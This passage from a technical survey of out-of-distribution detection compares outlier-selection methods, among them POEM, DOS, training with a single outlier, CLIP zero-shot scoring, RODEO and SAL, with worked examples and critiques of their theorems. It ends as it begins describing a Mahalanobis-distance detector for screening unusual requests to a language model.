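| ImageNet-1K | 66.94 ± 0.01 | 66.32 ± 0.24 | 67.81 ± 0.44 |

POEM's gain of 1.36 points on CIFAR-100 is the only gain from either selection rule that exceeds one point and is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-1K, POEM did worse than a random draw. The table also shows why Outlier Exposure beat POEM in Shen and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Outlier Exposure used the uniform target, which worked better than the energy loss in this setting. With random outliers, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was at least four points below every entry in the first row.

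Methods given the same number of outliers don't take the same computing time, because scoring and clustering the candidates also takes time. Ming and colleagues report that a CIFAR-100 classifier took 5.0 hours to train with random outliers and 10.3 hours with POEM. Tripling the number of random outliers raised the training time to 8.9 hours but lowered FPR95 only from 19.25% to 19.19%. POEM's FPR95 was much lower, at 15.14%, and its training took 1.4 hours longer. A shortened version of POEM, which stops selecting new outliers partway through training, took 7.9 hours. Its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of the tripled random outliers, 97.33% against 97.18%, and they don't report its FPR95.

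DOS adds less computation. Clustering took 0.046 of the 0.384 seconds for each training step on CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images. DOS also reached good results early, whereas random and greedy selection were still improving when training ended after 100 epochs, so a longer run with random outliers might have narrowed the gap.

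## Training with one outlier, and with outliers made close to the normal data

The detectors described so far serve classifiers with many classes and train on tens of thousands of outliers or more. In anomaly detection, the normal data are usually a single class, and two studies of this simpler setting seem to disagree about which outliers to use. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that a few random photographs are often enough, and that pictures resembling the normal class may be poor outliers when only a few are used. *RODEO* presents a way to generate outliers that resemble the normal class, on the grounds that these help far more than distant ones.

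### One class against the rest

Researchers usually build an anomaly detection test from a labelled dataset by treating one class as normal. With CIFAR-10, a detector might train on pictures of airplanes and then have to distinguish new ones from pictures of the other nine classes. Researchers repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the AUROCs. All percentages in this section are AUROCs unless otherwise stated.

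A detector with only one normal class can't use low class probabilities as a sign of an unfamiliar input. It can, however, learn to separate normal pictures from auxiliary outliers. Liznerski and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Both use a network that computes features $\phi(x)$, and both minimise the cross-entropy loss for the answers "normal" and "outlier". They differ in how they turn the features into a probability:

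$$p_{\text{binary}}(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}\phi(x)+b)}}, \qquad p_{\text{one-class}}(\text{normal}\mid x)=e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

The first is an ordinary binary classifier, which draws a flat boundary through the feature space. The second is a one-class method, which pulls normal pictures towards the origin and pushes outliers away from it in any direction. Suppose there is one feature, the normal pictures have values near 0, and the only training outlier has a value of 3. The binary classifier puts its boundary at about 1.5, so it scores a new picture at −3 as more normal than the training pictures. The one-class method gives that picture a probability of $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001, of being normal.

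The binary classifier did as well as the one-class method on most photographs, although this example suggests that it would need outliers on every side of the normal data. Unlike the classifier in the example, a deep network also learns the features. The table shows the results with a full pool of random pictures, which was 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-22K for the rest. The column without outliers is for Deep SVDD, an earlier method that only pulls normal pictures towards a centre.

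| Normal data | No outliers (%) | One-class with outliers (%) | Binary with outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet-30 (30 object classes) | 61.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 59.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| MVTec-AD (manufactured objects) | 64.0 | 70.1 | 66.1 |

On ImageNet-30, the binary classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat the best earlier method, which had reached 91.6%. With very few outliers, the one-class method was better, but the binary classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet-30 and CUB.

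Variety mattered less than one might expect from the 2018 results. A classifier trained to separate automobiles from beavers was fairly good at separating automobiles from the test anomalies, which included no beavers. Performance still rose when Liznerski and colleagues drew the outliers from more classes.

The number of outliers needed depends on the task. With nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous, the detectors needed more outliers, and the binary classifier reached only 86.6% even with the full pool. That task is closer to OOD detection for a classifier with many classes, so the result with 256 outliers may not hold for the CIFAR-100 classifiers in earlier sections.

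Random pictures also helped little on MVTec-AD, where the anomalies are defects such as damage to a screw, and adding more pictures made almost no difference. A network can learn to distinguish screws from cats and trucks without learning to detect scratches.

### The search for the best and worst outlier

Liznerski and colleagues then trained detectors with a single outlier and searched the pool for the pictures that helped most and least. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over many rounds:

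1. Choose 64 pictures at random from the pool.
2. Train a detector with each picture as its only outlier, and measure its AUROC on the test set.
3. Fill each of the 64 places with the best of three pictures drawn at random from the current set.
4. Replace a little over half of the pictures with similar ones. For each, draw 10,000 pictures from the pool, find the 50 closest to it pixel by pixel, and pick one of those at random.
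5. Occasionally replace a pair of pictures with ones that are close to both.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 50 rounds.

To find the worst outlier, step 3 keeps the worst of three instead. One search takes 3,264 evaluations, each averaged over two shortened training runs. For ImageNet, the researchers ran the search for only ten of the 30 normal classes.

| Benchmark | Outlier | One-class (%) | Binary (%) |
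|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, ten normal classes | Best | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet, ten normal classes | Worst | 39.2 | 26.3 |

With CIFAR-10 airplanes as the normal class, the one-class method trained with a single outlier image scored 85.2% with the best image and 37.4%, which is worse than guessing, with the worst. Deep SVDD scored 61.7% with no outliers, so the best image improved detection by over 20 points.

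The search shows how much the choice of outlier can matter, but it is not a usable selection rule, because it picks outliers by the AUROC they produce on the test anomalies. A developer who had those anomalies could train on them instead. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, since picking the highest of thousands of noisy results on one test set favours lucky training runs.

However, good outliers don't seem to be rare. A purely random search, which also used the test set, found single outliers with which the one-class method scored 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and 79.5% on ImageNet. For that method, the best single outlier worked about as well as 32 random ones. A developer who can't test each candidate would do better to use a few dozen random outliers.

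With ships as the normal class, the best outliers the search found for the one-class method were all brownish outdoor photographs. Pictures with colours like those of the normal class were more often among the worst outliers. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that outliers near the normal data may be less useful when there are few of them. This is an impression from looking at the selected pictures, and "near" here means similar in colour, not low in OOD score.

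### Coarse colour and the choice of loss

To find out which information in a single outlier matters, the researchers repeated the search with filtered pictures. A low-pass filter blurs a picture, leaving broad areas of colour, while a high-pass filter keeps mainly edges and fine detail. They filtered all training and test pictures the same way. For CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter kept only 16 of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel.

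With the one-class method, the best outlier scored 77.5% on these heavily blurred pictures, almost the same as the 77.7% on unfiltered ones, but only 68.8% on high-pass-filtered ones. So the benefit of a single outlier on CIFAR-10 came mostly from coarse colour and brightness, which fits with brown pictures being chosen for ships. The binary classifier gained less from this information, scoring 68.5% on blurred pictures and 66.4% on high-pass-filtered ones.

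The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. The one-class method again did better with blurred pictures than with edges (77.2% against 75.0%), but the binary classifier did better with edges (77.3% against 73.8%). Two searches of the same unfiltered pictures differed by up to 2.3 points, so the one-class method's 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

Liznerski and colleagues conclude that one-class methods are more robust than binary classifiers to the choice of outlier. The one-class loss draws normal pictures together and leaves other pictures where they are, so the detector can partly separate normal from abnormal pictures before it is trained on any outliers. An outlier then only corrects this separation. A binary classifier has no such starting point, so its boundary depends entirely on how the outlier differs from the normal pictures.

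The one-class method was modestly less sensitive to the choice of outlier than the binary classifier. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst outlier was 34.4 points for the one-class method and 38.3 for the binary classifier. On ImageNet, the gaps were 40.1 and 49.2 points. The one-class method did better with both the best and worst outliers, but a bad outlier still made it worse than guessing.

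### Detection with no outliers at all

A detector may not need outliers if it starts from features that another model has already learned. CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. Liznerski and colleagues compared each test picture with two captions, "a photo of a ship" (or whatever the normal class was) and "a photo of something". With $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the two similarities, the anomaly score is

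$$S(x) = \frac{e^{100 s_2}}{e^{100 s_1}+e^{100 s_2}}$$

If the similarities are 0.28 and 0.25, the score is about 0.05, and the detector classifies the picture as normal. This method needs no training pictures, normal or abnormal. The table compares it with a version fine-tuned on normal pictures and outliers.

| Normal data | CLIP, no outliers (%) | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
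| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet-30 | 99.88 | 99.90 |
| Textures | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 59.0 | 96.0 |
| MVTec-AD | 56.4 | 76.2 |

On everyday objects, CLIP performed so well without fine-tuning that training with outliers could add almost nothing. On digits and factory parts, it was barely better than guessing, and fine-tuning with outliers improved it greatly. The caption is probably part of the problem, because "a photo of a screw" describes a damaged screw as well as an intact one.

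CLIP was also very likely trained on many pictures of the test anomalies' classes, so the model has seen outliers even though the developer didn't choose any. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern. They note that CLIP's creators found only a small drop in performance after removing pictures that overlapped with the test data, but this removal would still leave other pictures of the same classes, such as frogs.

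### How RODEO makes near outliers

If a pool has nothing close to the normal data, a developer can generate it. Earlier GAN methods did this by using the classifier's uncertainty. RODEO relies instead on what existing models know about words and pictures. According to *RODEO*, outliers should be close to the normal data, diverse, and still distinguishable from it. The method works as follows:

1. **Choose labels.** Find words close in meaning to the name of the normal class, such as "nail" for "screw", and drop any that CLIP finds nearly synonymous. Add descriptions of damage, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
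2. **Alter normal pictures.** Add noise to a normal picture, then remove it in small steps with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into pictures. At each step, CLIP steers the result towards one of the labels. The amount of noise varies, so some pictures stay close to the original and others change more.
3. **Filter the results.** Discard a picture if CLIP finds it too similar to the name of the normal class. The limit is the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and wrong labels.
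4. **Train the detector.** Train a classifier with a reject class on the normal pictures and the generated outliers, and perturb both kinds of picture during training.

The filter guards against contamination, but it may be too strict for some tasks. A picture of a broken screw resembles a screw more than an unrelated photograph does, so the filter could remove many of the damaged objects requested in the first step.

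### What the distance theorem shows

The paper supports near outliers with a theorem about Gaussian data. Normal inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, test outliers from $\mathcal{N}(a,I)$ and training outliers from $\mathcal{N}(a',I)$, with the training outliers at least as far away as the test outliers. The classifier measures how far an input lies in the direction of $a'$ and puts its threshold halfway, at $\lVert a'\rVert/2$. If an attacker can move an input by a distance $\epsilon$, the two error rates add up to

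$$\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\Big)\Big] + \Big[1-\Phi\Big(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta-\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The first bracket is the share of normal inputs that the classifier rejects, and the second is the share of outliers that it accepts.

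Suppose the test outliers are 4 units away in the same direction as the training outliers. If the training outliers are also 4 units away, the threshold is 2 and both error rates are 2.3% without an attack. If they are 8 units away, the threshold is 4 and the classifier misses half of the test outliers. An attack of 0.5 units raises the miss rate to 6.7% in the first case and 69.1% in the second.

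In this model, distant training outliers are harmful even without an attack, but only because they shift the threshold. Moving them further in the same direction doesn't change how the classifier ranks inputs, so it doesn't change the AUROC, with or without an attack. The paper's experiments measure AUROC, so the theorem can't explain their results. Setting the threshold on normal data would also avoid the problem.

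The theorem doesn't imply that the nearest possible outliers are best, either. With training outliers only 2 units away, the threshold would be 1, and the classifier would reject 15.9% of normal inputs. In this example, the best training outliers are as far away as the test outliers, but the developer doesn't know that distance.

A second theorem concerns the diversity of the training outliers. If they all lie on one side of the normal data, test outliers on the opposite side go undetected. If they surround the normal data on a sphere, the best boundary is a smaller sphere, which detects test outliers in every direction. Chen and colleagues made a similar assumption in their theorem for ATOM. The one-class loss has a rounded boundary built in, which may be why it works better with a single outlier.

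### Near and distant outliers compared

In one experiment, *RODEO* varied the outliers' distance from the normal data in two earlier methods, ALOE and ATD, which also train on perturbed outliers. The task was to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Replacing Tiny ImageNet with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise made detection worse, especially under attack. But these replacements are both more distant and much less varied than Tiny ImageNet, and house numbers had already proved too narrow a set of outliers for CIFAR-10 in 2017.

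A second experiment kept RODEO's training procedure and changed only the outliers. In the "perturbed" columns, the attack alters both normal and anomalous test pictures.

| Normal data | ImageNet outliers, ordinary (%) | Generated outliers, ordinary (%) | ImageNet outliers, perturbed (%) | Generated outliers, perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 64.5 | 61.3 |
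| Handwritten digits | 90.0 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 94.6 |
| Head CT scans | 61.8 | 87.3 | 1.3 | 68.6 |
| Covid-19 images | 62.7 | 79.6 | 23.4 | 58.3 |
| MVTec-AD | 64.6 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 14.9 |

The generated outliers were much better for digits and medical images, made almost no difference for the two CIFAR datasets, and were slightly worse for ordinary MVTec-AD images.

Closeness alone doesn't explain these results. The paper gives each set of outliers a combined score for closeness and diversity. For CIFAR-10, blends of ImageNet and normal pictures scored higher than plain ImageNet pictures (3.34 against 3.21), but the detector trained on the blends reached only 59.4% on ordinary pictures. Each blend contains part of a normal picture, so training on blends as outliers may teach the detector to reject normal content. The score also can't separate closeness from diversity, because part of it counts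 how many normal pictures have an outlier nearby.

### Whether near outliers help on unperturbed inputs

The columns for ordinary pictures suggest that they can, but those detectors had trained on perturbed pictures, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Without that adversarial training, RODEO's AUROC on ordinary pictures rose from 87.4% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 87.3% to 96.1% for head scans, but under attack it fell to 0.0% on every dataset tested. Near outliers alone therefore give no protection against attacks, just as mining gave none in ATOM without perturbation. The paper doesn't compare near and distant outliers under ordinary training, and a developer who isn't worried about attacks would need that comparison.

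The results of the two studies can be roughly compared. On CIFAR-10, the binary classifier that Liznerski and colleagues trained on random pictures scored 96.1%, three points higher than RODEO without adversarial training, even though the classifier used a much smaller network. But their pictures were unusually well suited to the task because they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10.

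*Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that training with near outliers helps on ordinary inputs. The researchers found that existing detectors lost up to 20% of their performance when anomalies differed only subtly from normal data. They then fine-tuned a detector on synthetic anomalies close to the normal data, and it did considerably better than existing models on both subtle and ordinary anomalies, in tests that included medical images and quality control. But comparing it with other models doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers' distance from the normal data.

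Their outliers also did badly in RODEO's training procedure, with an AUROC of 29.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, possibly because adversarial training perturbs both normal pictures and outliers. If the two differ only slightly, the perturbations could hide the difference the detector is supposed to learn.

### Why the two findings are compatible

On CIFAR-10 the two studies largely agree, because random photographs did about as well as generated outliers in RODEO's comparison, even under attack. Near outliers helped on digits and medical scans. An ordinary photograph differs from a healthy scan in so many ways that a detector can reject it without learning what disease looks like. Liznerski and colleagues found the same limitation with factory parts. The difficulty of the task therefore seems to matter more than whether there is an attack, although an attack widens the gap. For head scans,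 generated outliers led by 25.5 points on unperturbed scans and 67.3 points on perturbed ones.

The number of outliers matters too. RODEO generates about as many outliers as there are normal pictures, and up to 3,000 when there are fewer than 100 normal pictures. Thousands of near outliers can give a detector many small differences to learn from, but a single outlier with the same colours as the normal class removes colour, the most useful cue, and leaves little else to learn from.

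Both studies also use CLIP, but Liznerski and colleagues used it as the detector, whereas RODEO uses it to make outliers and then trains another network on them. On unattacked images and without adversarial training, RODEO scored lower than CLIP without outliers on CIFAR-10 (93.1% against 98.5%) but much higher on digits (98.4% against 59.0%). In RODEO's tests on CIFAR-10, the CLIP detector fine-tuned with outliers fell from 99.6% to 0.3% under attack, while RODEO with adversarial training fell from 87.4% to 70.2%.

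## SAL, which separates outliers from unlabelled deployment data

Some of the inputs a deployed model receives lie outside its task, and these form a pool of outliers. Unlike random web pictures, they are the kind of outlier the detector has to reject. But they arrive unlabelled, mixed with a much larger number of ID inputs. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAL (Separate And Learn), which first picks likely outliers from this mixture and then trains a detector on them.

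### A pool that is mostly ID data

Du and colleagues call the unlabelled inputs "wild" data and model them as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of outliers. If $\pi = 0.1$ and the model receives 10,000 inputs, about 9,000 are ID and 1,000 are OOD.

Suppose the developer of the cat-and-dog classifier treats all 10,000 as outliers and uses the uniform target with $\lambda = 0.5$. The labelled dogs push the classifier towards 100% dog, while the dogs in the stream push it towards 50%. If both sets count in full, the best compromise for an unmistakable dog is

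$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1 + 0.5\times 0.9\times 0.5}{1 + 0.5\times 0.9} \approx 0.84$$

With 100 classes, the figure falls to 0.69. An ideal classifier would still give a fox 50%, so it would rank the fox as less familiar than the dog. Contamination narrows the gap between ID and OOD inputs without reversing their order. But a real network learns from a limited sample, and nine out of ten examples labelled as outliers are not outliers.

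### How SAL selects candidates

SAL compares inputs by their gradients. The gradient for an input lists how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. Du and colleagues use only the weights of the penultimate layer. The method has seven steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data.
2. Compute the gradient for each labelled example and take the average, $\bar\nabla$.
3. For each unlabelled input $\tilde{x}_i$, compute the gradient as if the predicted class $\hat{y}_i$ were the correct label, and subtract $\bar\nabla$. Call the result $g_i$.
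4. Find the direction along which these vectors extend furthest in total:

$$v = \underset{\lVert u\rVert_2=1}{\arg\max}\;\sum_i \langle u, g_i\rangle^2$$

5. Score each input by its squared extent in that direction:

$$\tau_i = \langle g_i, v\rangle^2, \qquad g_i = \nabla \ell(\tilde{x}_i,\hat{y}_i)-\bar\nabla$$

6. Select the inputs with $\tau_i > T$, where $T$ is a threshold that about 95% of ID data stay below.
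7. Train a binary classifier to separate the labelled ID data from the selected candidates, while continuing to train on the original classes. Its output serves as the OOD score.

The vector $v$ is the top singular vector of the matrix of all the $g_i$. ID inputs should have small gradients because the network already fits them well, so the larger gradients expected from outliers should largely determine the direction of $v$.

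SAL's score depends on the classifier's confidence because it uses the predicted label. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted class's logit is that class's probability minus 1, which is −0.02 for an input labelled 98% dog and −0.45 for one labelled 55% dog. The rest of the gradient scales with this value, so if the two inputs are otherwise alike, the second has a gradient 22.5 times as large and a score about 500 times as high ($22.5^2$). A fox that the classifier confidently labels a dog therefore scores about as low as a real dog, and SAL doesn't select it as an outlier. ATOM would rank that fox among the hardest outliers.

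A single direction can also miss a rare kind of outlier. Suppose ten outliers have $g = (3, 4)$ and one has $g = (4, -3)$, while the ID gradients are close to zero. Then $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the ten outliers each score 25 and the other scores 0. In their main experiments, Du and colleagues compute a separate $v$ for each predicted class, which should reduce this risk. They also tried averaging the score over several directions, but FPR95 rose from 5.73% with one direction to 7.78% with six. The stream in that test contained only one kind of outlier, photographs of textures, so there was little for extra directions to pick up.

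### The two guarantees

A theorem in the paper bounds two errors of the selection step. $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ is the share of ID inputs in the stream that SAL wrongly selects, and $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ is the share of outliers that it misses. With $n$ labelled examples, $m$ unlabelled inputs and $d$ network weights, the bounds hold with a probability of at least 0.9:

$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{8\beta_1}{T}R^*_{\text{in}} + O\Big(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\Big) + O\Big(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\Big)$$

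$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le \delta(T) + \text{terms that shrink as } n \text{ and } m \text{ grow}$$

$R^*_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can reach on ID data, and $\beta_1$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the weights. The term $\delta(T)$ doesn't shrink with more data. According to the paper, it is zero if

$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta_1 R^*_{\text{in}}} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$$

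where $\zeta$ is a minimum distance between the average gradient of ID data and that of the stream. Every classifier that does well on ID data has to show at least this distance.

The stream's average gradient is a mixture of the ID and outlier averages, so its distance from the ID average is $\pi$ times the distance between the two. If $R^*_{\text{in}}$ is close to zero, the outlier average has to be at least $1.011/\sqrt{\pi}$ from the ID average. This minimum distance grows as outliers become rarer, from 3.2 when 10% of the stream is OOD to 10.1 when 1% is.

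A further theorem concerns the final detector. With a probability of at least 0.89, its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible detector by at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\delta(T)}\left[\,3.5\,\delta(T) + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{9\beta_1 R^*_{\text{in}}}{T}\right] + \text{sampling terms}$$

where $L$ is the largest possible value of the binary loss. The second term in the brackets reflects contamination among the candidates. Its factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 9 when 10% of the stream is OOD and 99 when 1% is. The guarantee covers only new outliers from the same $P_{\text{out}}$ as those in the stream.

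Both theorems need many more examples than the network has weights, but large image classifiers usually have far fewer examples than that. The condition on $\zeta$ also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies $\zeta$ by ten, which can turn a failed condition into a satisfied one even though SAL would select the same inputs. The cause appears to be a step in the proof that divides each score by its maximum possible value, $M'$, but doesn't divide the lower bound on the average outlier score. This is valid only if $M'$ is at most 1. Du and colleagues report a $\zeta$ of 2.49 at $\pi = 0.5$, well above the required 0.71, but a $\zeta$ that large implies an $M'$ of at least 12. If the lower bound is also divided by $M'$, the bound on missed outliers approaches zero only if the average outlier score is close to $M'$. The bound on wrongly selected ID inputs doesn't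 depend on this step.

### Results when the stream contains the test outliers

The case for SAL therefore rests mainly on its experiments. Du and colleagues used half of the CIFAR training images as labelled data and mixed the other half with outliers from one other dataset. They tested the detector on different images from the same outlier dataset. This setup suits a deployed model whose future outliers resemble its past ones, but it gives the detector an advantage that the methods in earlier sections didn't have. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The table gives averages over five outlier datasets with $\pi = 0.1$.

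| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100 FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector trained without the stream | 10.30 | 42.81 |
| Outlier Exposure on the whole stream | 7.38 | 18.89 |
| WOODS | 3.77 | 7.80 |
| SAL | 0.71 | 1.88 |

WOODS (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) uses constrained optimisation to train on the whole unlabelled stream without filtering it. Outlier Exposure did much better than the detectors that didn't use the stream, even though 90% of the images it treated as outliers were in-distribution. This fits the calculation for the ideal classifier, in which contamination weakened the signal but didn't change the ranking.

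Most of SAL's lead over WOODS on CIFAR-100 comes from one test set, the scene photographs of Places365. On those, the methods respond very differently to the share of outliers:

| Share of outliers, $\pi$ | Outlier Exposure FPR95 (%) | WOODS FPR95 (%) | SAL FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63.63 | 32.71 | 6.21 |
| 0.1 | 60.24 | 29.58 | 3.53 |
| 0.2 | 55.68 | 29.78 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 40.21 | 21.87 | 1.27 |
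| 0.9 | 19.78 | 11.34 | 2.79 |

SAL was slightly less accurate than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100, at 73.71% against 75.96%. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to training SAL on only half the labelled pictures, but WOODS reached 75.22% with the same half.

With CIFAR-100 and texture photographs at $\pi = 0.1$, SAL missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID pictures. In a stream of 10,000, that would give 700 outliers and 333 ID pictures, so about 68% of the candidates would be real outliers. The share would be about half at $\pi = 0.05$ and about 94% at $\pi = 0.5$. FPR95 nevertheless stayed between 5.64% and 5.92% across all values of $\pi$, so even a large share of ID pictures among the candidates evidently does little harm to the final classifier.

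This makes it harder to tell how much the filter contributes. When Du and colleagues replaced their score with GradNorm, an earlier gradient-based score, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 23.84%. A bad filter is clearly harmful, but they don't report results for the same binary classifier trained on the unfiltered stream. The final training step matters too, since using the filtering score directly as the OOD score gave an FPR95 of 33.58%. *Medix* (2025), a later method for unlabelled wild data, keeps this training step but selects its candidates with different gradient statistics.

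### New kinds of outlier and near ones

SAL's advantage shrinks when the test outliers differ from those in the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Du and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 with 300K Random Images and tested on the usual five datasets. SAL's average FPR95 was 7.5%, about ten times its result with matching outliers, although training was also shorter. WOODS averaged 9.6% but had a slightly higher AUROC, at 97.9% against SAL's 97.5%.

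Near outliers are hard to detect even when the stream contains them. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, FPR95 was 24.51% for SAL and 38.92% for WOODS. With 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID data and the other 50 as outliers, it was 29.71% for SAL and 41.28% for WOODS. SAL therefore accepted about 25% to 30% of the outliers, compared with under 2% in the main experiments.

SAL's aim conflicts with selecting outliers near the boundary. SAL needs candidates that are clearly separable from ID data, because separability is its only evidence of which inputs are outliers. The most ambiguous inputs, which POEM would prefer, either fall below SAL's threshold or end up among wrongly selected ID images. ATOM similarly skips its hardest outliers to avoid contamination.

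### Differences between datasets

Another weakness of the main SAL experiments is that every ID image in the stream comes from CIFAR and every outlier comes from elsewhere. A filter could separate them by sharpness or cropping instead of content, the shortcut that *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns about.

The SCOOD benchmark used in that paper exposes this shortcut by sorting test pictures by content. A dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier, even though many of the outliers come from the same dataset. Suppose a test has 10,000 CIFAR pictures and 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet, of which 1,000 show CIFAR classes. A detector that recognises only the dataset would get a perfect score if all the Tiny ImageNet pictures counted as OOD. Under the SCOOD rule, 11,000 pictures are ID, and the detector has to accept 10,450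 of them to reach a 95% acceptance rate. After accepting all the CIFAR pictures, it still has to accept 450 of the 1,000 ID pictures from Tiny ImageNet. Since it can't distinguish these from the outliers, it also accepts about 45% of the outliers.

One of SAL's tests may show the same problem. Du and colleagues mixed cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures into the unlabelled data for a CIFAR-100 classifier and tested on shrunken ones, which gave an FPR95 of 43.11%. When they swapped the two formats, the FPR95 was 19.30%. A detector that had learned only content should transfer well between cropped and shrunken pictures from the same dataset. But Tiny ImageNet also resembles CIFAR-100 in content, which could also cause errors, so the effect of format is unclear without a test in which the formats match.

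In a real stream, ID and OOD pictures often come from the same camera, so camera differences can't help separate them. If the labelled pictures came from another camera, SAL might include ordinary dogs among the candidate outliers because their format is unfamiliar. Its mixture model assumes that ID inputs in the stream follow the same distribution as the labelled data. *Teach AI What It Doesn’t Know* (Du, 2026) lists SCONE, a 2023 method for streams that contain both new kinds of content and familiar content in a new form. It also lists later work on language models, including HaloScope, which uses unlabelled model outputs to detect false statements.

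### Sorting the pool into ID, OOD and discarded inputs

Earlier methods for SCOOD grouped the pool into clusters and called every picture either ID or OOD. Predictive sample assignment adds a third option, which is to leave the picture out. After 30 epochs of training on labelled data, the method sets two energy thresholds from the labelled pictures. For CIFAR-10, it then sorts the pool in every epoch as follows:

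- **ID:** the energy is lower than that of 90% of the labelled pictures. The picture joins the training set with its predicted class as its label.
- **OOD:** the energy is higher than that of 70% of the labelled pictures. The picture gets the uniform target.
- **Discarded:** the energy lies between the two thresholds.

An additional loss draws features of the same class together and pushes them away from the features of selected outliers. The method ends by retraining the network on the final selection.

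On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with Tiny ImageNet as the pool, the method had an FPR95 of 13.06%, compared with 22.79% for ET-OOD, the best of the clustering methods. Without the discarded group, its FPR95 was 20.49%. On CIFAR-100, the method still accepted 60.37% of outliers, compared with 76.90% for ET-OOD.

The gain came mostly from better ID selections. Of the pictures the method assigned to ID classes, 80% belonged there, compared with 14% for ET-OOD. The method's outlier set was 92.9% pure and ET-OOD's was 89.8%, but neither was much purer than the original pool, which was about 89% outliers. The pool's share can be calculated from ET-OOD's counts because ET-OOD sorts every picture into one of the two groups.

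Plain Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 50.53% with this pool, slightly worse than the 46.03% of a network trained without outliers. In the SAL experiments, Outlier Exposure helped considerably even though only 10% of the pool was outliers. The training set-ups differ, but these results suggest that a close match between training and test outliers can matter more than a clean pool.

The paper also varied the threshold for outliers, which shows the cost of choosing only obvious ones. With the ID threshold fixed, the CIFAR-10 results were:

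| Share of labelled pictures beyond the OOD threshold | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 34.88 |
| 5% | 19.34 |
| 10% | 13.69 |
| 30% | 13.06 |
| 50% | 14.19 |

A strict threshold selects outliers that are both fewer and more obvious, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. Moving the threshold into the range of ordinary ID pictures let in few of them here, because little of the pool was ID. In a stream of 10,000 inputs with $\pi = 0.1$, a threshold that 30% of ID pictures exceed would let in about 2,700 of them and at most 1,000 outliers. A threshold that 5% exceed would let in about 450 ID pictures.

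## Detecting unusual requests to a language model

A developer could use an OOD detector to screen requests to a language model, treating ordinary requests as ID data and rejecting any that look unlike them. This protects against misuse only if harmful requests are also unusual. Bai, Jones and colleagues tried this at Anthropic as a side experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

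### Ten harmful prompts against a larger model

Bai and colleagues used two collections of conversations between crowdworkers and language models. In the first, which served as ID data, the workers asked for help with tasks such as answering questions or editing documents. In the second, which served as OOD data, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery.

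The detector uses the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes for a prompt. From the helpfulness prompts it calculates the average activation vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector $x$ from the average takes this variation into account. Bai and colleagues subtract a second distance, whose matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the individual variances but ignores the correlations:

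$$S(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

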